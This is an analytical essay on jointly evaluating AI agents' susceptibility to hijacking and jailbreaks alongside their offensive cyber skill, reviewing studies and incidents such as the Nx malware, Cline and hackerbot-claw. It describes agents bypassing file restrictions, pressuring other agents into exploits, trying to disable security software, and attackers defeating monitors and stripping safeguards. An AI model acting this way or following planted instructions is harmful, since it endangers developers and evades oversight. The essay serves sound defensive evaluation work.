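# Evaluating an AI model's susceptibility to manipulation together with its offensive capability

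## The two properties and how each is tested today

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have two properties that matter especially to computer security. Susceptibility is how easily someone can manipulate a model into acting against the wishes of its developer or its user. Offensive capability is what a model can contribute to a cyberattack when no safeguards restrict it, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. AI companies and government institutes test for both, mostly separately, and publish a separate number for each.

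The same model can now have notable results in both kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The report also gives the rate at which attackers could still redirect Astra by planting text for it to read.

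### A coding agent in a stranger's repository

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project's repository (the folder with its code, documentation and settings) to a laptop and asks an AI coding agent to install the project and run its tests. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. This one reads some files, runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. Many developers switch on automatic approval, so nobody checks each command before it runs.

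The damage such an agent could do depends on its permissions, meaning the data, tools, accounts and network connections its owner lets it use. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes tighter controls for coding agents, identifies running commands as the broadest permission. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read stored passwords, rewrite the project's history or install software, all with the developer's privileges.

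A stranger might also have altered the repository, either by getting a change accepted into the project or by taking over a contributor's account. The stranger has no access to the laptop and does not know what the developer will ask for. The stranger controls only some text that the agent will probably read, such as the project's documentation, an instruction file that loads automatically, a comment in the code or the output of a test. If that text redirects the agent, the stranger has hijacked it. Hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, happens when a third party manipulates an agent through content the agent reads. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists emails, websites and code repositories as typical sources of such content.

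Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, tried this on the 2025 versions of two popular coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They planted 314 different instructions in files of coding rules, gave the assistants ordinary programming work and recorded which commands ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. When a planted instruction told an assistant to find the developer's cloud credentials, the assistant began by searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the home directory. This shows that a manipulated assistant can work out for itself how to achieve an attacker's goal. But searching files is much easier than writing an exploit, so it doesn't show whether an assistant would manage harder attacks.

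In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), by contrast, the attacker did all the technical work. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues planted ready-made malicious scripts in 20 real repositories, put a secret on the test machine and counted an attack as successful if the secret reached a dummy server. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, leaked the secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked it to run the project's tests and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. The model needed no hacking skill because it only had to run a file without checking it first, and a request to run the tests made that more likely.

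A hijacked agent can do harm even if it has no skill at cyberattacks. But its offensive capability matters more when the attacker leaves more of the work to it.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in hijacking the user is normally the victim. The jailbreaker looks for a way of asking that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out that jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Because some unblock only minor misbehaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs, a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how severe they are.

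Safeguards against misuse come at two levels. Developers train model-level safeguards into the model, so that it declines certain requests or ignores commands that appear in a web page. They place system-level safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on Astra's predecessor, describes both. In addition to safety training, it describes classifiers, programs that recognise particular kinds of content or activity. These monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is producing it. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time, and a third looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. A user who persuades the model to comply may still get nothing if one of the outer layers blocks the output.

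### Why hijacking is possible at all

Conventional software has a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the website's database executes it as a command. Programmers prevent this with a type of query that keeps the database from reading user input as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no way to enforce that separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any file the agent opens all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. On this view, hijacking may never be completely fixed.

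Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own earlier output, and they train the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish the sources by their tags. They wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they gave the models text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. If the models relied on the tags, the probes should have registered almost no "user" signal. In three of the models they registered between 79% and 88%, so the style of the text had more influence than its tag.

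This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. That explains why a model can resist every known attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. It may have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track who is speaking.

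The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the name "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that place instructions in material an application later retrieves. They showed that such attacks could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat and of code-completion tools, and they listed code imported from repositories as one route. They also noticed that an attacker might not have to script the attack, since stating the goal could be enough for the model to work towards it. This was a qualitative observation about the fairly weak systems of 2023, and they expected more autonomous systems to make such attacks easier.

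The underlying mistake is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

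No single component had broken its rules. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and could not keep them apart, so the user could borrow that permission. The coding agent is in much the same position because it holds the developer's privileges while reading a stranger's text. Hardy proposed replacing file names with tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it, so that the compiler would write a user's output only where that user could write. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anything equivalent to Hardy's remedy can exist inside one.

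The resulting advice is to limit what the agent can touch and to assume that a successful hijacker can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow. This is a sensible bound on the worst case, but it leaves open how many people could bring that case about. Most strangers given a command line on somebody's laptop would not know how to get from there into the company's servers, but a capable enough agent might.

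### How evaluators test each property

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of manipulation attempts that succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how a hijacking test measures it. The evaluators give an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, such as one with email and a calendar, and place an attack in the data the agent will come across. The attack is an instruction to do something else, such as send a file to an outsider. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

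An attack success rate means little without the number and kind of attempts. On a model from late 2024, CAISI succeeded 11% of the time with the strongest attack from an existing collection and 81% with the best attack it developed for that model. Evaluators call attacks developed for a particular model adaptive attacks. In a separate set of five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. Jailbreak tests have the same structure, with the attack in the user's messages. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of hostile prompts and with automated attackers that adjusted their approach over a conversation. In the second test, the model passed only if it resisted every attempt.

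*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, calls a model cyber-capable if, when set up as an agent, it can perform offensive-security tasks such as discovering flaws, exploiting them, moving from one machine to the next, and chaining these steps together. Many tests of offensive capability are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden string. Others are closer to real work. ExploitGym has 898 cases in which the agent is given an input that triggers a flaw in real software and must turn it into a working exploit. ExploitBench, which CAISI used to test the Chinese model Kimi K3, gives partial credit by counting the milestones a model reaches on the way to an exploit.

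Developers use such results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Liu and colleagues' planted instruction also supplied only a goal, and the threshold does not specify where the goal must come from.

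### Two tests, two configurations

An evaluator measuring what a model can do has to prevent refusals, because a refusal is scored the same as a failure. Siddik notes that OpenAI ran its most demanding cyber-capability evaluation without the classifiers that protect the public product. Some developers go further and test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this when it measured how well its model Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign.

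Evaluators must leave at least some safeguards on to test how well a model resists manipulation, because those safeguards provide the resistance. The number left on varies even within one report. For Astra's external hijacking test, OpenAI supplied a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", a saved version of the model with its protections active. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. The jailbreak tests ran without the production safeguards, so they measured only the resistance trained into the model.

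The configuration tested can matter more than the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of its older model Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5, released with cybersecurity classifiers, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers detect cyber work and pass it to that older model. Fable 5's score alone therefore shows how well the classifiers work, but very little about the skill of the model behind them.

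The tasks differ as well. Hijacking tests mostly measure whether an agent will take one harmful step, such as forwarding a file or running a script, while capability tests openly assign long and difficult work. This is true even in evaluations that report both kinds of results, such as CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers hijack an agent in 10% of attempts and that the same model completes 60% of exploit tasks with its safeguards off. Multiplying these rates to estimate that 6% of attempts would end in a working exploit assumes that the agent is as easy to divert into an hour of hacking as into forwarding an email, that it hacks as well when tricked as when told, and that no classifier steps in. If classifiers stop the agent at its first suspicious command, 6% is far too high. If the attacker can try again, or targets the agent during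 the kind of task where it checks least, the risk over a whole campaign may be several times greater. Neither test provides the information needed to tell which case applies. We therefore need to know when the two numbers, read separately, misrepresent the risk and when they are good enough.

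## Deciding when the two must be evaluated together

Whether separate scores for susceptibility and offensive capability are enough depends on who manipulates the model and what they want from it. A thief who wants a file forwarded gains nothing from the model's ability to write exploits, but a user who jailbreaks it for help with an attack wants that ability. The two can lead to harm in five ways, and they combine differently in each.

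| Route to harm | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | Does offensive skill add to the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hijacks an agent inside a victim's network | The outsider | Some of the text the agent reads | Yes, if the agent's tools give the skill an outlet |
| A user jailbreaks a model to get help with an attack | The user | The conversation, and a computer on which to run the results | Yes, the skill is what the user is after |
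| An agent manipulates other agents | The manipulating agent, sometimes with a person behind it | The messages it sends them | Yes, but persuasion matters first |
| A target hijacks the agent that is attacking it | The agent's owner | The agent, though the target controls what it reads | Yes, but susceptibility reduces the danger |
| An agent does harm with nobody manipulating it | Nobody | Nothing | Yes |

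Evaluators can't infer a model's susceptibility to manipulation from its offensive capability, or the reverse. In a public hijacking competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general capability.

### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

An outsider wants to hijack an agent mainly because of its position in the network. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive capability with AI developers, calls such an agent an attack vector, a pivot point that is already inside the network and has access the outsider lacks. Liu and colleagues planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The hijacked assistants searched for credentials, created new user accounts and changed authentication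 settings.

Ordinary malware may stop when a machine differs from what its author expected, but a hijacked agent can adapt. An outsider can therefore plant the same general instruction in many repositories, and how far each attack gets depends partly on the agent's skill.

A jailbreaker doesn't need access to anyone's network, because anyone with a computer can use a working exploit from a chat window. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers often mistake hijacking for jailbreaking and then ignore it, since they think of jailbreaks as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. The confusion also matters for evaluation, because a jailbreaker wants to use the model's skill and a hijacker may not.

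A successful jailbreak doesn't always give an attacker the model's full offensive skill. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators gave the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers. The model refused most of these requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. An attacker would not have needed a jailbreak for that kind of work, so a low jailbreak rate would have been falsely reassuring.

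### Agents that manipulate other agents

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine widely used models and left the four to plan and hold the conversations on their own. The overall success rate on 70 harmful requests was 97.14%. All of these models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that jailbreaking no longer requires a human expert.

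*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) compared more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Attackers with better scores on a broad knowledge test succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Ability in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than ability in science and mathematics. Success at this stage therefore seems to depend more on skill at persuasion than at hacking, and an exploit-writing benchmark would not measure persuasion. A target also has no single attack success rate, because the rate depends on the attacking model.

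Once an agent has been manipulated, it can use any hacking skill it has, provided its tools let it act. Irregular saw this happen in a simulated company, without an outsider planting any text. A lead agent planned research and passed tasks to an analyst agent, which had a command line and an ordinary account on the company's internal wiki. A user asked for facts that appeared only in a restricted document, and the analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent, which had instructions not to take no for an answer, invented an angry board of directors, pressed the analyst repeatedly, and finally ordered it to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's source code, used it to gain administrator access, and returned the restricted information.

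### When the attacker's agent is the one being fooled

Susceptibility helps defenders when the agent belongs to an attacker. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs decoy services with deliberate weaknesses. When an agent exploits a decoy, which is good evidence of hostile intent, the decoy replies with text designed to hijack the agent. Mantis can trap the agent in a long series of pointless steps, which wastes the attacker's time and money, or lead it to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. Against agents running on 2024 models, Mantis was effective more than 95% of the time.

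This defence gets weaker as developers train models to resist hijacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore designed traps that don't rely on hijacking. One decoy requires a written change request before it releases credentials, and the wording of that request helps identify the attacking model. Their method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. *AgentSnare* (2026) builds new decoys as the agent explores. In tests with 15 web applications and four attacking models, no agent exploited the real target within three tries.

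On this route, a more susceptible agent is less dangerous, but only when its owner is malicious. In that case, an evaluator who added susceptibility and skill into one danger score would wrongly count susceptibility as increasing the danger. A hostile server can hijack an honest security tester's agent in the same way, making the tester the victim of an ordinary hijacking.

### Harm without a manipulator

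Irregular contrasts the attack vector with what it calls a threat actor, an agent that takes offensive action against its owner even though neither its designers nor an attacker told it to. The analyst that broke into the wiki is one example.

A second simulation is a borderline case. An intruder in the company's chat system asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file that was malware, and the server's security software blocked the file. The agent was likely to give up at that point, but in some runs it tried to switch the protection off, although the intruder had asked only for a download. Its standing instructions described downloads as urgent and told it not to accept errors.

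Irregular lists several things that seem to encourage this behaviour, including free use of a command line, prompts that stress urgency, and "access denied" messages, which can lead an agent to look for a way around the block. The prompts in both simulations were forceful, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. A hijacking test would miss this behaviour because it scores an agent's response to an attack, and here there may be no attack. To detect it, an evaluator would have to give a skilled agent long stretches of ordinary work with obstacles and observe what it does.

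### Three questions

Susceptibility and skill can make each other worse when an outsider hijacks an agent, when a user jailbreaks a model, and when one agent manipulates another. These cases may call for a joint test, which measures how much of an offensive task an agent completes while someone is manipulating it. Whether a particular system needs one depends on three questions:

1. Can the manipulator reach the model's skill through the tools available?
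2. Does the skill add harm beyond what the permissions already allow?
3. Do the same safeguards stand against both manipulation and offensive use?

The question about reach comes first because a model's skill does no damage if the model has no way to use it. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that security analysts should study the model together with its tools, credentials and approval rules. A model with hidden malicious behaviour may be harmless if it has no authority to act, while a modestly susceptible model with too many privileges can do a lot of damage.

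What counts as an outlet depends on the manipulator. A jailbreaker needs only a chat window, but a hijacker needs the agent to act, or its output to reach something else that will act on it. For example, Liu and colleagues found that taking away an assistant's terminal didn't fully stop attacks, because the assistant could write malicious code into a file that the developer would later run. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a similar problem in web applications that display a model's output without checking it for code the browser will execute.

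To estimate how much harm hacking skill adds, an evaluator can imagine replacing the model with one that follows instructions equally well but can't hack. If the agent holds an administrator's password for the company's servers, the unskilled replacement could also delete everything, so skill adds little. If the agent has an ordinary account on a network with weak internal defences, skill may account for most of the damage. Irregular's analyst had permission to read the wiki's ordinary pages but needed hacking skill to reach the restricted one.

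How much risk a jailbreak adds depends on what the user could do anyway, including with free models. One of these is Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the numerical weights that make it up so that anyone can run it. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Told to attack and given initial access, it completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. A user therefore gains a lot by jailbreaking one of the best closed models, but little by jailbreaking one that is no better than Kimi K3.

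Whether evaluators can combine separate results depends on whether the same safeguard protects against both hijacking and hacking. Suppose a classifier watches for manipulation and a network block limits what the agent can attack. The block works the same way even if someone fools the classifier, so evaluators can test each alone. But if a single monitor approves or rejects every action, a manipulator who can make harmful actions look innocent gets past the only barrier to both hijacking and hacking. The two failures then happen together, so multiplying separately measured rates would understate the risk.

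Shared monitors of this kind are already in wide use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and since August 2026 it has been the default on most plans. Willison describes two studies of it by Anthropic. In one, none of 720 hijacking attempts succeeded against three current models running in auto mode. In the other, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for approval. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Auto mode seems to review commands much better than people do, but neither study shows how often it would stop a skilled, already hijacked agent that was breaking an attack into harmless-looking steps.

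Adaptive attacks give some reason to worry about shared defences in general. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises work by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. The same search methods worked for both jailbreaking and hijacking.

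If a manipulator can't reach the model's hacking skill, a hijacking test is enough. If the manipulator can reach the skill but it adds no harm beyond what the model's permissions already allow, evaluators need a hijacking test and a careful review of those permissions. If the skill is reachable and does add harm, they should plan a joint test. When the safeguards are separate, they can first make a rough estimate from separate results, though they would still be guessing how well the model hacks when tricked. When the safeguards are shared, even that estimate is unreliable, and evaluators have to run the whole attack with the safeguards on.

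### An email assistant and a coding agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an assistant called Email-Bot that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. Even if Email-Bot can't run code, a stranger can try to hijack it by sending an email and, if that works, make it forward private messages or send phishing emails to the owner's friends. Willison imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. The owner could lose several other accounts this way, and the attack takes no hacking skill.

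The assistant can't use the model's ability to write exploits here, so separate tests are enough and the evaluator can ignore the exploit-writing score. The more useful test is a hijacking test whose tasks match the assistant's real permissions. CAISI's simulated workplace comes close to this.

That changes if the assistant passes its summaries to a second agent with command-line access. As Matsuoka points out, an agent that can only draft text may still pass a malicious instruction to one that can act. The evaluator then has to ask the three questions about both agents together.

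The answers are different for a coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop with a command line and network access. An attacker who manipulates the agent can clearly use its offensive skill, but whether that skill adds harm depends on what the attacker wants. Stealing passwords stored on the laptop takes little skill, because the developer's privileges already give access to them. Getting past a restriction, or moving from the laptop into the company's servers, takes more.

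The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a mild version of this in November 2025 on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, as Willison reports. A web page contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect cloud credentials from a file. Antigravity's file-reading tools were blocked from opening that file, so the agent read it through the command line. This took no exploit, but the agent did have to find a tool that the restriction didn't cover. A more skilled model can presumably get past stronger restrictions.

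The same monitor often guards such an agent against both hijacking and dangerous commands. When it does, all three answers are yes, and the agent needs a joint test in the configuration developers use. The owner can change the answers by running the agent in an isolated container without credentials or a network connection. The agent might still escape the container, but evaluators can measure most of that risk by telling the agent to escape in an ordinary capability test.

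### Open-weight models

Jailbreak resistance protects little once a model's weights are public, because whoever hosts the model can remove its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a malicious user can retrain the model for harmful work, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Researchers routinely do this too. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, needed attacker models that would not refuse, so they removed the safeguards from 22 models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of public variants that people have tuned to disable safeguards, and concludes that developers can at best make removing safeguards laborious.

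Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive this treatment, with little success so far. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed some of this unlearning, and a user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The framework claims only that simpler add-on safeguards help to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

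The relevant measure for misuse of an open-weight model is its capability without safeguards. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in safeguards active when it measured capability. This probably had little effect on the exploit-development score, because the model refused none of the exploit-development tasks CAISI checked. If a model did refuse such tasks, the same set-up would understate what a determined attacker could get from it.

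Hijacking is different because the person hosting the model is usually the one who needs protection. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no reason to remove the model's resistance to planted instructions. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model held out longer against automated adaptive attacks than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. A company can use those results to choose a model, but they are almost no help in judging how useful GLM-5.2 would be to a criminal. The one exception is that a criminal's agent would have the same resistance, so a decoy like Mantis would find it harder to hijack.

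A joint test of an open-weight model should therefore focus on hijacking and use the deploying company's own tools and monitors. The developer can't monitor copies that other people run, so any system-level safeguards are the host's responsibility.

### The case for looking only at permissions

Some security experts would skip most of this analysis because they think the damage a hijacker can do depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on its skill. The best-known version of this view is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three. Willison recommends removing one of them rather than relying on filters that catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

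Meta's Rule of Two extends the idea beyond data theft. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems. The agent keeps its access and its ability to make changes, but a filter removes any data that doesn't come from trusted authors.

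This approach gives the right answer for the email assistant, where the worst outcomes require no skill. It also doesn't depend on estimates of how good the latest model is at hacking, which may be out of date within months. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. Willison likes it because it uses fixed rules rather than relying on an AI model to judge whether a request is safe.

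But permissions don't matter for jailbreaks, where the attacker supplies the computer and wants only the model's help. Meta acknowledges this by listing "attacker uplift", along with agents' own mistakes, among the threats its rule doesn't cover.

The rule also allows an agent to combine untrusted inputs with the ability to act, so long as it has no sensitive access. Willison, posting as simonw on the forum Hacker News, objected that this pairing can still do harm. The amount of harm depends on how skilled the agent is. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web and can send requests to any address. A hijacker could use an unskilled version to send spam, but could use a skilled one to look for flaws in other people's websites without needing any of its owner's private data.

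Software enforces an agent's permissions, and an agent with offensive capability may be able to defeat that software. A list of permissions therefore shows what the owner intended the agent to reach, which may be less than it can reach. Irregular's analyst agent had permission to read ordinary wiki pages but ended up with an administrator's access. The Antigravity agent was able to read a credentials file that it wasn't supposed to read.

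Willison seems to have moved partly towards this view. Writing about auto mode in August 2026, he remarked on how effective frontier models had become at finding ways through firewalls, and concluded that agents should run without access to harmful tools or data. He still thinks the remedy is to restrict permissions, and for hijacking he is probably right. But the restrictions have to be strong enough to contain the particular agent, and the owner can find out whether they are only by testing the agent's skill.

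## What real attacks on agents have exploited

In the best-documented incidents since July 2025, attackers mostly exploited what agents could reach, as we would expect if permissions matter far more than skill. The manipulated agents ran a command that someone else had prepared, searched for files, or refused. Agents also took part in skilled intrusions, but on the instructions of the people they were working for.

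### Malware that gives orders to the victim's agent

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traced this to an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the assistant's public repository, and it went out automatically in the next release. The code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete local files and remove storage, servers and user accounts from the cloud, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

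A syntax error kept the code from running, so customers lost nothing. If it had run, the assistant would have needed only the developer's credentials and no hacking skill.

A month later, attackers got into Nx, a set of software build tools that developers install about six million times a week. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the project, explains that the attackers hid commands in the title of a pull request (a proposed code change). An automated workflow ran the commands, which let the attackers reach the token Nx used for publishing, and none of these steps required AI. They then published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed online for four hours.

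The malware itself collected passwords and access tokens from each machine where it was installed. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with the approval prompts switched off, and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, called this the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way.

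The AI tools added little to the attack. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an investigation by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about half the victims had at least one of the tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The AI search succeeded in less than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it sent out held fewer than 100 valid secrets. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, so ordinary code stole most of them. The attackers then used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

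The attackers rewrote their prompt twice during the attack. In one version, they told the agent it was an authorised penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems. Wiz linked that phrase to refusals. The attackers asked only for a list of file names, so a less suspicious wording might have passed as a routine task.

Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups both incidents as malware that calls on AI. Neither is a hijacking in the strict sense, and the difference matters for testing. The Nx malware was already running with the developer's privileges and posed as the user when it prompted the agent, so training an agent to distrust web pages and documents does not protect against it. The model's unwillingness to assist with apparent theft did help, and evaluators measure that in jailbreak tests. An agent also gives such an attacker no new access. It can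 adapt its search to an unfamiliar machine, but at least in 2025 it did this badly.

### The hijacked agent at Cline

A case at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, was closer to the stranger's-repository scenario. In December 2025 the company set up an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to sort bug reports filed on its public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands.

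The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger and, in *Clinejection* (2026), describes testing it on his own copy of the repository. He used a report whose title was written to look like an error message and included a request for the agent to install a helper program. The agent installed the program in every attempt, and the installation ran whatever code the program's author had put in it.

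Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to bug reports, but not change the code. These limits didn't protect the publishing credentials, because the agent's workflow shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker who could run code in the agent's workflow could plant files for the release workflow to pick up, and so steal the credentials.

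Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but the company deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline considers the change harmless, though the same token would have let the intruder distribute malware.

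The thief probably got the token by hijacking the agent. Khan found traces of tampering in the nightly workflow from around the start of February. He called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the thief used it.

If he is right, the agent only ran one installation command. The hard part was getting from there to the publishing credentials, and Khan had already released a free tool that automates it. The attacker relied on software for that part and needed the agent only for initial access. As with Irregular's analyst, though, the agent's listed permissions understated what could be reached through it. A skilled agent might have found the same path when given only a goal.

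### HackerBot-Claw on both sides

Later that February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the software company DataDog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (*hackerbot-claw*, 2026) documents five techniques, most of which exploited automated workflows that ran a stranger's code, or commands contained in a file or branch name, with the project's own privileges. Sharma says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four repositories, and in another that it ran in at least six.

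The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for flaws. The attacker stole a powerful token, made the repository private and deleted years of releases. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company says the attacker used the remaining access on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The malware was conventional code that stole passwords and keys from the systems running that version.

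This was a skilled, multi-step intrusion that involved an AI agent, but nobody had hijacked the agent. Cohen (2026) concludes in *Hackerbot-Claw* that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, while a model wrote the attack code and handled the rapid retries. The account once pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a repository, which suggests automation. But someone also started its workflows by hand ten times, over four sessions.

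The same attacker tried to hijack another agent and failed. A project called ambient-code used Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change that replaced the reviewer's instruction file with orders to alter the project's front page and post a fake approval. Claude detected the attack within 82 seconds, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later the attacker disguised the orders as ordinary project policy, and Claude refused again.

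Cohen calls this the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution, but the reviewer's permissions would have limited the damage anyway. Sharma notes that the reviewer could not write files or push changes to the repository. It could post comments, so the fake approval was probably the most the attacker could have got. Two refusals are also too few to show that Sonnet 4.6 resists hijacking better than the Opus 4.5 agent in Khan's tests, especially since a request to install a helper program looks much more like routine work than a request to vandalise a page.

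The attacker also reused the method from the Nx attack. They used credentials stolen from Trivy to publish a tampered version of its editor extension, which quietly started up to five different coding agents on a developer's machine, again with approvals off. A prompt of about 2,000 words presented credential theft as a compulsory legal investigation. A later version told the agents to publish what they found in a new repository under the developer's account. Cohen found no such repositories, so there is no known victim.

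### Criminal tools and researchers' demonstrations

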